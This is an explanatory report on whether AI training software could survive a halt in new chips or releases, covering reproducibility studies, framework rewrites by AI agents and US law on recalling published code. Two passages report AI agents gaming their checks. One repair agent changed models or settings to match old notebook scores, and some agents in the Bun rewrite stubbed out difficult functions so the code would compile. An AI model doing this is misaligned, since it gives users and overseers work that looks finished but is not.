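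From version 2.15, PyTorch provides no ready-made wheels for Volta or the two generations before it, Pascal and Maxwell. According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), owners of these chips can stay on 2.14, whose wheels remain available, or build a newer version themselves. Volta's main data-centre chip, the V100, therefore had official wheels for about nine years. The CUDA 12.8 builds that first supported Blackwell lasted only about a year. PyTorch removed them in April 2026, as it had announced in *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026), because newer CUDA versions had replaced 12.8.

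### Building from source

Someone who can compile PyTorch can get around some of these problems. For PyTorch 2.15.0, they need Python 3.11 or later, a fairly recent C++ compiler, the CUDA Toolkit and 10 GB of free disk space. They download the repository with its submodules, set TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST to the compute capabilities of the GPUs they want to support, and start the build. The first build takes 30 to 60 minutes. A V100 owner would enter 7.0 and use a toolkit from the CUDA 12 series.

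Users can build PyTorch from source for a chip only if NVIDIA's compiler recognises that chip. The compiler in CUDA 12.4 does not recognise Blackwell, so adding Blackwell's number to the list of target chips does not help, and nobody outside NVIDIA can readily add the chip to a closed compiler. Users can build new PyTorch versions for old chips as long as the new code remains compatible with the old toolkit. PyTorch's developers still test one CUDA 12.6 build to catch any break in that compatibility. If they stopped work, V100 owners would have to find such faults themselves.

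### What happened when researchers re-ran old code

Most attempts to run old research code fail. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel and colleagues tried to run more than 860,000 notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from GitHub. About 24% ran without an error and 4% gave the same results as before.

Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, studied 12,106 machine learning notebooks from 75 competitions on the website Kaggle. These notebooks should have been easy to reproduce, because each had run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less and used only the competition's data. They ran each notebook up to ten times with current software and counted it as reproducible if its scores did not differ significantly from the original score. Of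 the 12,106 notebooks, 3,171 (26%) passed. Of those, 1,900 raised an error, for instance while drawing a chart, but still produced good predictions.

One notebook failed because of a change in XGBoost, a machine learning library. The classes in the notebook's data were numbered from 1 to 7, but newer versions of XGBoost require the numbering to start at 0.

Jin and colleagues tried reinstalling the old versions. They looked up which packages each notebook used and chose the latest version of each package from before the submission date. The success rate dropped to 12%. In 365 cases they could not build a usable environment at all, because old wheels were missing, packages had conflicting requirements or the installation took more than 30 minutes.

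The experiment didn't test an offline copy, so it doesn't show that one would fail. Kaggle runs its notebooks in container images and no longer offers images more than two years old, so Jin and colleagues had to guess the old software versions and install them on top of a current image. With the original image, each notebook would have run with the same software as on the day it succeeded. The result is therefore a strong argument for saving the complete image instead of a list of version numbers.

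Other studies have found the same weakness in research code. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) tied 39 test cases to particular versions of machine learning repositories and later tried to run them. It could evaluate only 13 at first and 24 after limited repairs. The paper cautions that a failure today does not mean the code was faulty when it was published. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) covers code from a leading software engineering conference and found that none of the packages from 2015 and 2016 ran. Of the 40 packages from other years that did run, 11 took a lot of effort.

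In *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026), an AI agent spent about 12 hours trying to run 83 repositories of tools that look for anomalies in computer logs. Dependencies largely determined whether a repository ran. Nearly half of the repositories that did not run at all had no list of dependencies, and the others had outdated or incomplete lists.

Jin and colleagues also built an agent that adapts old code to new software. It runs a notebook, gives the error message and the score to a language model, runs the model's revised version and repeats this up to 16 times. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent made 3,292 of 8,210 failed notebooks (40%) reproducible, at an average cost of $0.65 per notebook attempted, or about $1.60 per success. A single revision would have fixed only 16%, so most of the gain came from repeating the cycle.

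The agent could match a notebook's old score without preserving the program. Annotators compared a sample of notebooks before and after the repair and judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's versions equivalent to the originals. In many of the others, the agent had changed the model or its settings to reach the old score. With the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the agent had a higher success rate of 45%, but only 53% of the repaired notebooks were equivalent.

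The gpt-oss-120b result is more relevant to somebody with no internet connection. The model's weights take up roughly 60 GB and fit on the same disk as the software, so a laboratory could keep a repair tool with the code it might need to repair. Better models have come out since, so 45% is probably a low estimate of what is possible now. But a ten-minute notebook is much easier to repair than Megatron. To check a repair to a training library, engineers would have to run it on many chips and watch for small errors that might only show up after days.

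None of these studies used the software of a large training run, and all of them put old code into a new environment. They are good evidence about the prospects of somebody who finds a bare repository in an archive ten years from now, but much weaker evidence about those of a company that keeps its cluster and container image unchanged.

### If chips and software stay as they are

Suppose a restraint regime stopped both the production of new AI chips and the release of new software. Existing clusters would already have matching drivers, libraries and frameworks, and no new chip or release would make them incompatible. The clusters would keep working until the hardware wore out.

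How long the hardware would last is uncertain. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that faulty GPUs and GPU memory had interrupted its training run on 16,384 H100 chips 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year, and half would be left after a little over seven years. Many faults go away after a restart, so the true loss was probably lower. But older chips may fail more often, and power supplies, cables and cooling pumps wear out too. Owners can repair some servers with parts from broken ones. The V100s still in use after nine years suggest that a shrinking cluster could be useful for about a decade.

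Software from the day of the freeze would work as well at the end of that decade as at the beginning. Its users would miss any speed improvements made elsewhere, but they could train the same models in the same way.

### If new chips arrive without new software

If PyTorch and the training libraries were no longer publicly available but factories kept making better chips, old wheels would not contain machine code for the new chips. Since version 2.11, PyTorch's Linux wheels for CUDA 13 have included some PTX, so part of the framework might run on a later chip, but anyone who wanted good performance would have to port the software.

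The chip maker must do the first part of that work, which is to write the driver, the compiler and the mathematical libraries. Nobody can use the chip without these, so a company that wants to sell chips will write them with or without the PyTorch Foundation. A small team with a clone of PyTorch could then add the new chip's number to the build settings and fix what broke. This might take days or weeks if the new generation resembled the old one.

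Getting the full speed out of the chip takes longer. Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *FlashAttention-3* that the previous version of their code for the attention part of a transformer ran correctly on the H100 but reached only 35% of its theoretical peak. Their new version, written for that chip, reached up to 75%. A laboratory with old software and new chips could similarly lose half the speed of some operations until somebody rewrote the code.

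According to PyTorch, 487 people contributed 2,995 changes between versions 2.13 and 2.14, which gives an idea of how much effort this and other work normally takes. One change prepared PyTorch's compiler for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A team that only wanted to train language models on one type of chip could ignore most of the rest, such as improvements for Intel's GPUs or for complex numbers.

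### When the maintainers stop

Open-source projects often lose their maintainers without any government's involvement. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) covers 28 tools for testing how machine learning models cope with difficult or hostile inputs. In January 2026, only five had received a code change in the previous 180 days. The researchers estimate that half of such projects become inactive by this measure within about 3.4 years. One of the inactive tools, CleverHans, had more than 6,400 stars on GitHub. Machine learning repositories that are released once and never updated are also very common, according to *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025).

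CleverHans still works for anybody with the right versions of its dependencies, but its users no longer get fixes. For a framework, security fixes are the most urgent. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a malicious model file could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it, even in a mode meant to prevent this. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw. If the maintainers had stopped work at version 2.5, users would have had to find and fix it themselves, or open only files they trusted. That risk is tolerable on a disconnected cluster that trains its own models, but much worse for a company that downloads models from strangers every day.

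Ordinary bugs can be more troublesome for large training runs. Some cause a crash, which engineers notice, but others make a gradient slightly wrong, so the model learns badly for no obvious reason. Today an engineer who suspects such a bug can search thousands of reports from other users and often find a solution. After a withdrawal, each group would have to investigate alone, and several might spend weeks on the same fault without knowing it. Groups with experienced engineers could manage this, because they have the source code of everything except the vendor's closed libraries. A small laboratory that had always relied on the next release would be safest keeping to models and settings it knew worked.

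## If the code were lost, how hard would it be to write again?

So many disks hold copies of PyTorch and Megatron that a complete loss of either is unlikely. If it happened, the training method would be far easier to rewrite than the rest of the code. The method (predict the next token, measure the error, compute the gradients, adjust the weights) takes a few hundred lines. Most of the code in the public repositories is engineering that lets thousands of chips carry out the method quickly and keep running for months.

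### The method in a few hundred lines

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has spent years writing the smallest training programs he can. His *microgpt* trains a small language model with 200 lines of Python and no other software. The file includes a tokeniser, automatic differentiation, a network like GPT-2's, the Adam optimiser and the training loop. "Everything else is just efficiency", he writes. The method fits in one short file, but efficiency makes a large difference to how long training takes. Plain Python does perhaps a few million arithmetic operations a second, while the theoretical peak of one H100 chip is 990 trillion. The Python program would need hundreds of years to do what the chip could do in a minute.

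*nanoGPT*, an earlier program by Karpathy, is fast enough to be useful. Its model and training loop are about 300 lines each, and it reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight A100 chips. But it runs on PyTorch, so it only shows how short a training script can be when a framework is available.

Karpathy's *llm.c* does not use PyTorch, and its simplest version is about 1,000 lines of C for an ordinary processor. Willison's (2024) *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* reports that the GPU version had grown to about 4,000 lines by May 2024, when it could train the same small GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes for $20. Around that time, it was about 7% faster than the latest test build of PyTorch. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes a larger run that took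 a day on one server with eight H100s.

The program can be this short because it trains only one family of models. PyTorch has to compute gradients for any network a user defines, whereas Karpathy derived the gradients for GPT-2's layers by hand and coded them. Anyone who changes the network's design has to do the same for the new parts. The 4,000 lines of *llm.c* replace a framework for this one purpose, but they still depend on NVIDIA's cuBLAS and NCCL libraries, and optionally on cuDNN for attention.

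Other programmers have ported *llm.c* to Go, Java, Rust, Swift, Zig and several other languages. *Llm.🔥*, a rewrite in the language Mojo, runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips, and its kernel library alone has 16,993 lines. Its developer measured it at 1.27 times the speed of PyTorch on an Apple laptop with 32-bit numbers. PyTorch is easier to beat on that laptop than on an NVIDIA data-centre chip, because its developers give the NVIDIA chip much more attention.

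In January 2026 Karpathy reported that a model trained with his newest program, nanochat, for 3.04 hours on eight H100s had beaten the largest GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. The run cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for OpenAI in 2019, according to the post that Willison (2026) quotes. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* puts the code at about 1,000 lines, again on top of PyTorch. *Nanochat*, an outside guide to the program, gives a later record of 1.65 hours and a count of about 15,000 lines, which includes the code for fine-tuning the model and chatting with it in a browser. Better chips, data and algorithms account for much of the saving since 2019, so the low price is weak evidence of the code's quality. But at that price, one programmer with a rented server can now train a model of GPT-2's ability.

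### What a large run adds

All of these results come from single machines. A large run first needs software, such as Megatron or DeepSpeed, to divide the model among chips, which must exchange results thousands of times an hour.

The basic procedures for this are short. Suppose N chips each hold G bytes of gradients and need the sum. In a ring all-reduce, each chip cuts its gradients into N pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds, every chip holds one piece of the finished sum, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each chip sends

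2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × G bytes

which stays just below 2G however many chips join. A student could program this in an afternoon. NCCL also has to discover how the chips are wired together, choose a route for each message, and keep data moving while the chips calculate. Most of the work goes into that.

Kernels are similar. A programmer can write a correct matrix multiplication in about ten lines, but the fast versions depend on the size of a particular chip's memories and the order in which it fetches data.

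The software must also recover from faults. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions from all causes, or one every 2.8 hours. After each one, the software must stop the other chips, find the broken part, bring in a spare and go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint holds at least 840 GB. If a restart takes 10 minutes and the software saves a checkpoint every hour, each interruption wastes about 40 minutes on average, and the cluster loses roughly a quarter of its time. If it saves every 10 minutes, the loss falls to about 9%. Meta reported that it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training and that only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

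A new training library could start without most of this automation. Its owners would need engineers on call day and night to restart failed jobs by hand, and their cluster would sit idle more often.

### What slower software costs

Engineers measure the speed of training software by its utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into useful arithmetic. It gives the length of a run directly:

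time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Take a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the size of GPT-3's, on 1,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation,

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

At 10% the same run takes about 117 days. At $3 an hour per chip, the rate Karpathy paid for his nanochat run, the cost rises from about $2.1 million to $8.4 million. The owner could instead use 4,000 chips and still finish in 29 days, if the software worked as well on that many chips.

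Published figures show how much real programs differ in the share of the hardware's maximum computation they achieve. The table's figures for *llm.c* and *nanoGPT* are based on the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *llm.c* needed about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its 10 billion tokens, and eight A100s could have done at most 1.35 × 10¹⁹ in 90 minutes, so it achieved 55% of the maximum. *nanoGPT*'s standard settings add up to about 300 billion tokens, which explains why it took days while *llm.c* took 90 minutes. The figure for GPT-3 is an estimate from Google's paper *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022). The two ByteDance figures come from *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compares the Chinese company's modified version of Megatron with the public one.

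| Software and model | Chips | Utilisation | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nanoGPT*, 124 million parameters | 8 A100 | about 26% | 45 days |
| *llm.c*, 124 million | 8 A100 | about 55% | 21 days |
| OpenAI's software for GPT-3, 175 billion | V100 cluster | 21% | 55 days |
| Public Megatron at ByteDance, 175 billion | 12,288 | 41% | 28 days |
| ByteDance's modified Megatron, 175 billion | 12,288 | 55% | 21 days |
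| Meta's software for Llama 3, 405 billion | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 27–31 days |

The last column only converts the percentages into days, because neither *nanoGPT* nor *llm.c* could run the example without new code to divide the model. But *llm.c*'s 55% shows that a small program can keep one server as busy as the best software keeps a large cluster, if it has NVIDIA's libraries. The hard part is maintaining that percentage as the number of chips grows.

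OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most capable language model of 2020, with software that used 21% of the hardware's capacity, about half as much as today's libraries use. A laboratory that lost those libraries and wrote mediocre replacements would pay more and wait longer, but it could still train large models.

### Frameworks that already exist

Nobody would need to write a framework from scratch unless several separate projects disappeared at once. A team that lost PyTorch could move to JAX, which Google developed independently. The team would have to rewrite its scripts and retrain its engineers, which is tedious but much less work than writing a new framework.

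China has two frameworks of its own. Baidu, the search company, released PaddlePaddle as open source in 2016. In its *ERNIE 4.5 Technical Report* (2025), Baidu says it trained the ERNIE 4.5 models with PaddlePaddle and reached 47% utilisation with the largest language model, which puts the framework level with the American ones. Huawei designed MindSpore around its own Ascend chips and published it in 2020. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes using MindSpore to train a model of 200 billion parameters on 2,048 of those chips. An American order to the stewards of PyTorch and JAX would not affect either Chinese framework.

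Laboratories have also replaced the training library on its own. DeepSeek says that its engineers built HAI-LLM from the ground up.

These projects prove that a company can write the software again, but not that it can do so cheaply. Baidu and Huawei employed large teams for years, and those teams could study PyTorch and TensorFlow while they worked. Much of their effort went into features that a single laboratory would never use, such as support for phones, older kinds of network and thousands of rarely used operations.

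### Rewrites by AI agents

In 2026, two projects tested how much of this work AI agents can take over. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a small PyTorch-style framework that agents at NVIDIA wrote in about two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes or run the tests themselves. The agents proposed a change, compiled it, ran the tests, compared the results of selected operations with PyTorch's, and kept the change if it passed.

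The result has about 202,000 lines, including 54,000 lines of tests and 56,000 in a separate collection of kernels. The core, which stores arrays, computes gradients and manages the chip's memory, has 63,500. Xu and colleagues do not publish a pass rate for the tests. They trained three small models with the framework, and the error fell much as it did under PyTorch, but each step or pass through the data took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long.

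At a slowdown of four times, near the middle of that range, the 29-day example run would take 117 days. The comparison is rough, because a small model gives the chip so little work at a time that delays in the surrounding software dominate, and a large model would hide some of those delays. But *VibeTensor* also scaled badly, processing only 1.7 times as many samples a second with four chips as with one. It has no complete system for training on many chips, the part of the public stack that took the most engineering.

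Some of the delay came from what Xu and colleagues call the "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are reasonable on their own work badly together. The agents had put a single lock on the whole gradient engine to keep two gradient calculations from interfering, so independent calculations had to queue and fast kernels stood idle. Another fault appeared only after many training steps. The software was adding new gradients to memory it had never cleared, and the model gradually went wrong, though a single-step test would have passed. The agents fixed the fault and added a longer test. The individual kernels were often good. One attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in one setting but only two thirds as fast in another.

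*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports a better result with a larger program. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time as they rewrote its 535,496 lines of Zig in another programming language, Rust. After 11 days, the new version passed the complete test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux, that meant more than 60,000 tests, none of them skipped or deleted. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

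Sumner began by discussing with Claude for three hours how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Then one agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth corrected them. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions. The finished version was 2 to 5% faster than the original in his benchmarks. It also had 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. Most were in lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

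Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from a favorable story about Claude. Some outside confirmation comes from Willison, who searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new version. This means Anthropic is distributing that version to its customers.

Neither project recreated missing software. Bun's agents worked from the old program, file by file, and had a test suite that did not depend on the language the program was written in. *VibeTensor*'s agents copied PyTorch's design and checked their answers against PyTorch. The models behind both projects had very likely been trained on the source code of PyTorch and Bun. The "high-level guidance" for *VibeTensor* came from a team that included Yangqing Jia and Tianqi Chen, who had created well-known machine learning frameworks. A beginner who gave the same agents worse goals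 might have ended up with much less.

If PyTorch vanished, its tests would vanish too, because they are in the same repository. Programmers could replace many of them. They can check a gradient without another framework by shifting one weight slightly and measuring how much the error changes. They can also check a fast program against a slow, simple one like *microgpt*, or a version that uses a thousand chips against a version that uses one. Published model weights are useful for testing too. *llm.c*'s test loads GPT-2's weights and checks the predictions, then runs ten training steps and compares the errors with PyTorch's. Without PyTorch, the test could use answers recorded from an old run.

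The models' training on the original code could help as much as the tests. An open-weight coding model trained on PyTorch's code would still be able to reproduce much of its structure, as long as somebody had software to run the model. Because the agents may have been trained on the original code, these projects are weaker evidence about how well AI can invent a framework. They are not much weaker as evidence about recovery after a withdrawal, since the models used then would also have been trained on that code.

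Agents and people would probably take longer to recover the lost speed than to get the program working. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training systems, had agents compete to train a small GPT as efficiently as possible. After about 10,000 runs, it found them very good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas. They depended on records set by people to keep improving. Most of the ideas needed for a rewrite are already in published papers, which suits agents with those strengths. The contest used a small model, though, so it provides little evidence about faults that appear only on thousands of chips.

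A team with experienced engineers, current AI agents and the chip maker's libraries could probably write a working replacement for one kind of model and chip within a few months. Making it fast would probably take another year or more. The least certain assumption is that the libraries would still be available. If cuBLAS and NVIDIA's compiler had disappeared too, the team would have to write machine code for a chip whose inner workings NVIDIA has only partly documented.

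### What the engineers know

One objection is that the important knowledge is not in the code. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a famous version of this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American bomb designers and concluded that much of the designers' skill was judgement learned from colleagues and tests, which documents could not fully replace. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft.

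Large training runs require judgement. When the error jumps, an engineer has to decide whether the cause is a damaged chip, a bad batch of text, a learning rate that is too high or a mistake in the code. The repository contains the code for all the remedies but hardly any guidance on which to choose.

The JUPITER experiment gives an idea of how much such skill matters. The fourteen-fold gain in speed there corresponds to a rise in utilisation from roughly 2% to about 26%.

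Engineers have written down more of this knowledge than the objection implies. Along with the paper *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model it trained on 992 A100 GPUs. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months and replaced more than 100 machines. When the error began to climb uncontrollably, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. The logbook records which attempts failed. ByteDance's *MegaScale* explains how to find one slow chip that is delaying 12,000 others.

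Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a fault that would be very hard to guess, though anyone who has read the account can check for it in a minute. Its engineers had trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens when they noticed that it was scoring worse than it should, although the error looked normal. They eventually found that the chips sharing each layer had all started from the same random numbers, so parts of the layer began as copies of one another. They fixed the mistake and restarted the run from the beginning.

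Such accounts help engineers find known problems faster, but they cannot cover the faults of a library that nobody has written yet. The leading companies also publish much less about their runs than Meta did in 2022. But training engineers can practise far more cheaply than bomb designers could. A run on eight chips reveals many mistakes within an hour, and engineers need a large cluster only to find the faults that depend on scale.

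Thousands of people have worked on these libraries or used them in large runs, and they would still have that knowledge if the software were withdrawn. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on a generation passing without practice. In the first years after a loss, the companies that employ these people could rebuild from experience. A new group with money and chips but nobody who had managed a large run would have a much harder time. If it started at 2% of peak, as the JUPITER consortium did, the 29-day example run would take it about 19 months.

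## Can an owner or a government lawfully call back published code?

A laboratory with a working copy of PyTorch or Megatron still needs the legal right to use it. The copyright owner might try to end that right by revoking the licence, or a government might ban the software regardless of the licence.

### Revoking a licence

JAX and DeepSpeed use the Apache 2.0 licence, under which each contributor grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Each contributor also grants a patent licence, which a user loses only by suing someone on the claim that the software infringes a patent.

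The BSD licence, which covers PyTorch and most of Megatron, permits "redistribution and use in source and binary forms" on a few conditions and has no clause on how long the permission lasts. The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, has no such clause either.

An owner could try to exploit that gap, because American law sometimes lets people take back permission they gave for nothing in return, whereas permission under a contract lasts as long as the contract provides. But in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about software for model railways, a federal appeals court observed that open-source developers gain economically from their licences even when they charge nothing. That supports treating the licences as contracts. A court would also hesitate to let NVIDIA cancel its permission after it had encouraged companies to build on Megatron. No prominent American case has ended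 with an owner revoking a BSD or MIT licence from users who kept to its conditions.

PyTorch would be even harder to recall because it has many copyright owners. Its licence file lists Facebook, Google, New York University and several others, and contributors generally keep the copyright in their own work. The PyTorch Foundation controls the name and the official repository, but it cannot revoke permissions that other people gave.

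American copyright law also lets authors end a licence after 35 years, whatever the licence's terms. A volunteer who contributed to PyTorch in 2017 could try this in 2052. The rule does not cover work that employees write for their employer, which makes up most of the code in all four projects.

An owner who cannot revoke the old licence can still choose a stricter one for the next version. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped the BSD licence for future releases. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last BSD version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The company could not stop the fork, because the BSD licence allowed anyone who had that version to develop it. If NVIDIA stopped releasing Megatron under an open licence, its customers could also fork the last open release, although they would have to find their own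 engineers.

### Published software in US export law

The Export Administration Regulations let the US Department of Commerce require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the regulations do not apply to unclassified software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the software on a public website is enough, so the ordinary export rules do not cover the source code of any of the four projects.

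Huawei's experience shows how much the exclusion matters. In May 2019 the US government put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Google then stopped supplying its closed apps and services for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could still use Android's open-source code. The exclusion also lets Huawei download PyTorch, and in 2023 the company joined the PyTorch Foundation.

NVIDIA's closed libraries are a harder case, because its limits on redistributing them may mean that they do not count as published.

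The exclusion has two exceptions. The first is published encryption software, which generally stays under the regulations unless it is a compiled program whose public source code meets certain criteria. The second is files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The Commerce Department could try to add a similar exception for training libraries by amending the regulation, without a new law from Congress. But an export rule would leave American users free to keep the software, and it would be very hard to enforce against people abroad who already had it.

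### How the government lost control of encryption

The encryption exception is left over from a dispute in the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program, in June 1991, while the Senate was considering a non-binding resolution in favour of government access to encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he told a federal court that he gave the program away so that it would spread widely before the law could forbid it.

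PGP soon reached users around the world, and US Customs investigated Zimmermann for three years. If convicted, he would have faced 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a way around the rule. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explained that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code. MIT Press therefore printed PGP's complete source code in a typeface that computers could scan. In January 1995 the publisher asked the department to confirm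 that the book was exempt. It got no answer, wrote again with a ten-day deadline, and published in March. The department did rule that a floppy disk with essentially the same code as Schneier's book was a defence article.

By September 1995, Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was describing how to rebuild PGP from its printed source code. He wrote in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995) that book distributors abroad were selling the volume without waiting for the State Department.

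Activists repeated the exercise with PGP 5 in 1997, taking 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanning them. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) recounts that about 80 volunteers corrected the text until the program compiled. Before the scanning was finished, somebody put an electronic copy on a Dutch server, presumably illegally, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The law therefore delayed only the people who obeyed it. Much of the method for training a language model would be far easier to carry abroad on paper, since the 4,000 lines of Karpathy's *llm.c* would fill 80 pages at 50 lines a page.

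### What the courts decided about source code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged US export controls on encryption in court. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turns a hash function into an encryption method. The controls did not cover hash functions, and Snuffle was partly meant to show that this distinction made no sense. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a description of it in English, and the academic paper about it, although it later dropped this requirement for the paper.

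Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1997 she barred the government from enforcing its encryption rules against him or others who wanted to publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. But she suspended that order while the government appealed.

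In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three appeal judges agreed with the district judge. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and did not think code lost its free-speech protection because it also works as a tool. The encryption rules required a licence before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Such a licensing system must set a short deadline for decisions, give applicants prompt access to a court, and place the burden of proof on the censor. The encryption rules had no deadline once an official referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

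The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as expressive. The third judge, Thomas Nelson, dissented. He argued that most people who download encryption code want to encrypt their messages and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is more like supplying a device than speaking. His argument would apply well to PyTorch, since few of its users read its source code.

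Less than five months after the ruling, on 30 September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

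Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more lasting decision. He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can outweigh that protection. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid and sent that question back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

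On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed developers to export most open-source encryption code without a review. They only had to email the government the code's internet address, or a copy, by the time they published it. They didn't have to screen downloads, and putting the code online did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

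The appeals opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited for the rule that the US government can't ban code, is no longer a precedent. *Junger* binds federal courts in only four states, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The government gave up most of its controls by changing its own regulations.

Congress could therefore ban the publication of training libraries without repeating the faults in the encryption rules. The ban could define the software clearly, set deadlines and allow appeals. But under the Sixth Circuit's test, the government would need to show that the ban would reduce a real harm "in a direct and material way". That would be difficult for Megatron, which thousands of people already have, but easier for a new library not yet released.

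In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that barred Eric Corley, the publisher of a hackers' magazine, from posting or linking to DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. Film studios had sued him over the program. The judges accepted that code is speech, but they upheld the order because it was aimed at what the program did. Programs that decrypt DVDs are still easy to find despite the order.

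### Gun files, Tornado Cash and sanctions

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, published files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol in May 2013. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the organisation to take them down while the department considered whether arms-export rules applied. Defense Distributed removed the files, but copies spread on file-sharing sites.

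The organisation sued in 2015 and failed to get a temporary order against the restriction. An appeals court agreed in 2016 that the possible harm to national security justified leaving the restriction in place during the case, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the organisation publish. The files went back online on 27 July, and a judge in Seattle blocked the new policy four days later at the request of several states. In 2020 the government wrote the firearms exception into § 734.7, and in 2021 another appeals court allowed the rule to take effect. After eight years the government had a workable rule against posting the files without a licence, but the files were still circulating.

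The dispute over Tornado Cash concerned software that was already running. The software mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. Its central programs run on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers, and its developers had given up the ability to change or stop them. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

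GitHub removed Tornado Cash's repositories and suspended its developers' accounts the same day. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted a copy of the code for teaching and research. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code as long as they did not use Tornado Cash for a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the repositories. GitHub had removed more than the law required, and other hosting companies might do the same if a new rule on training software were unclear.

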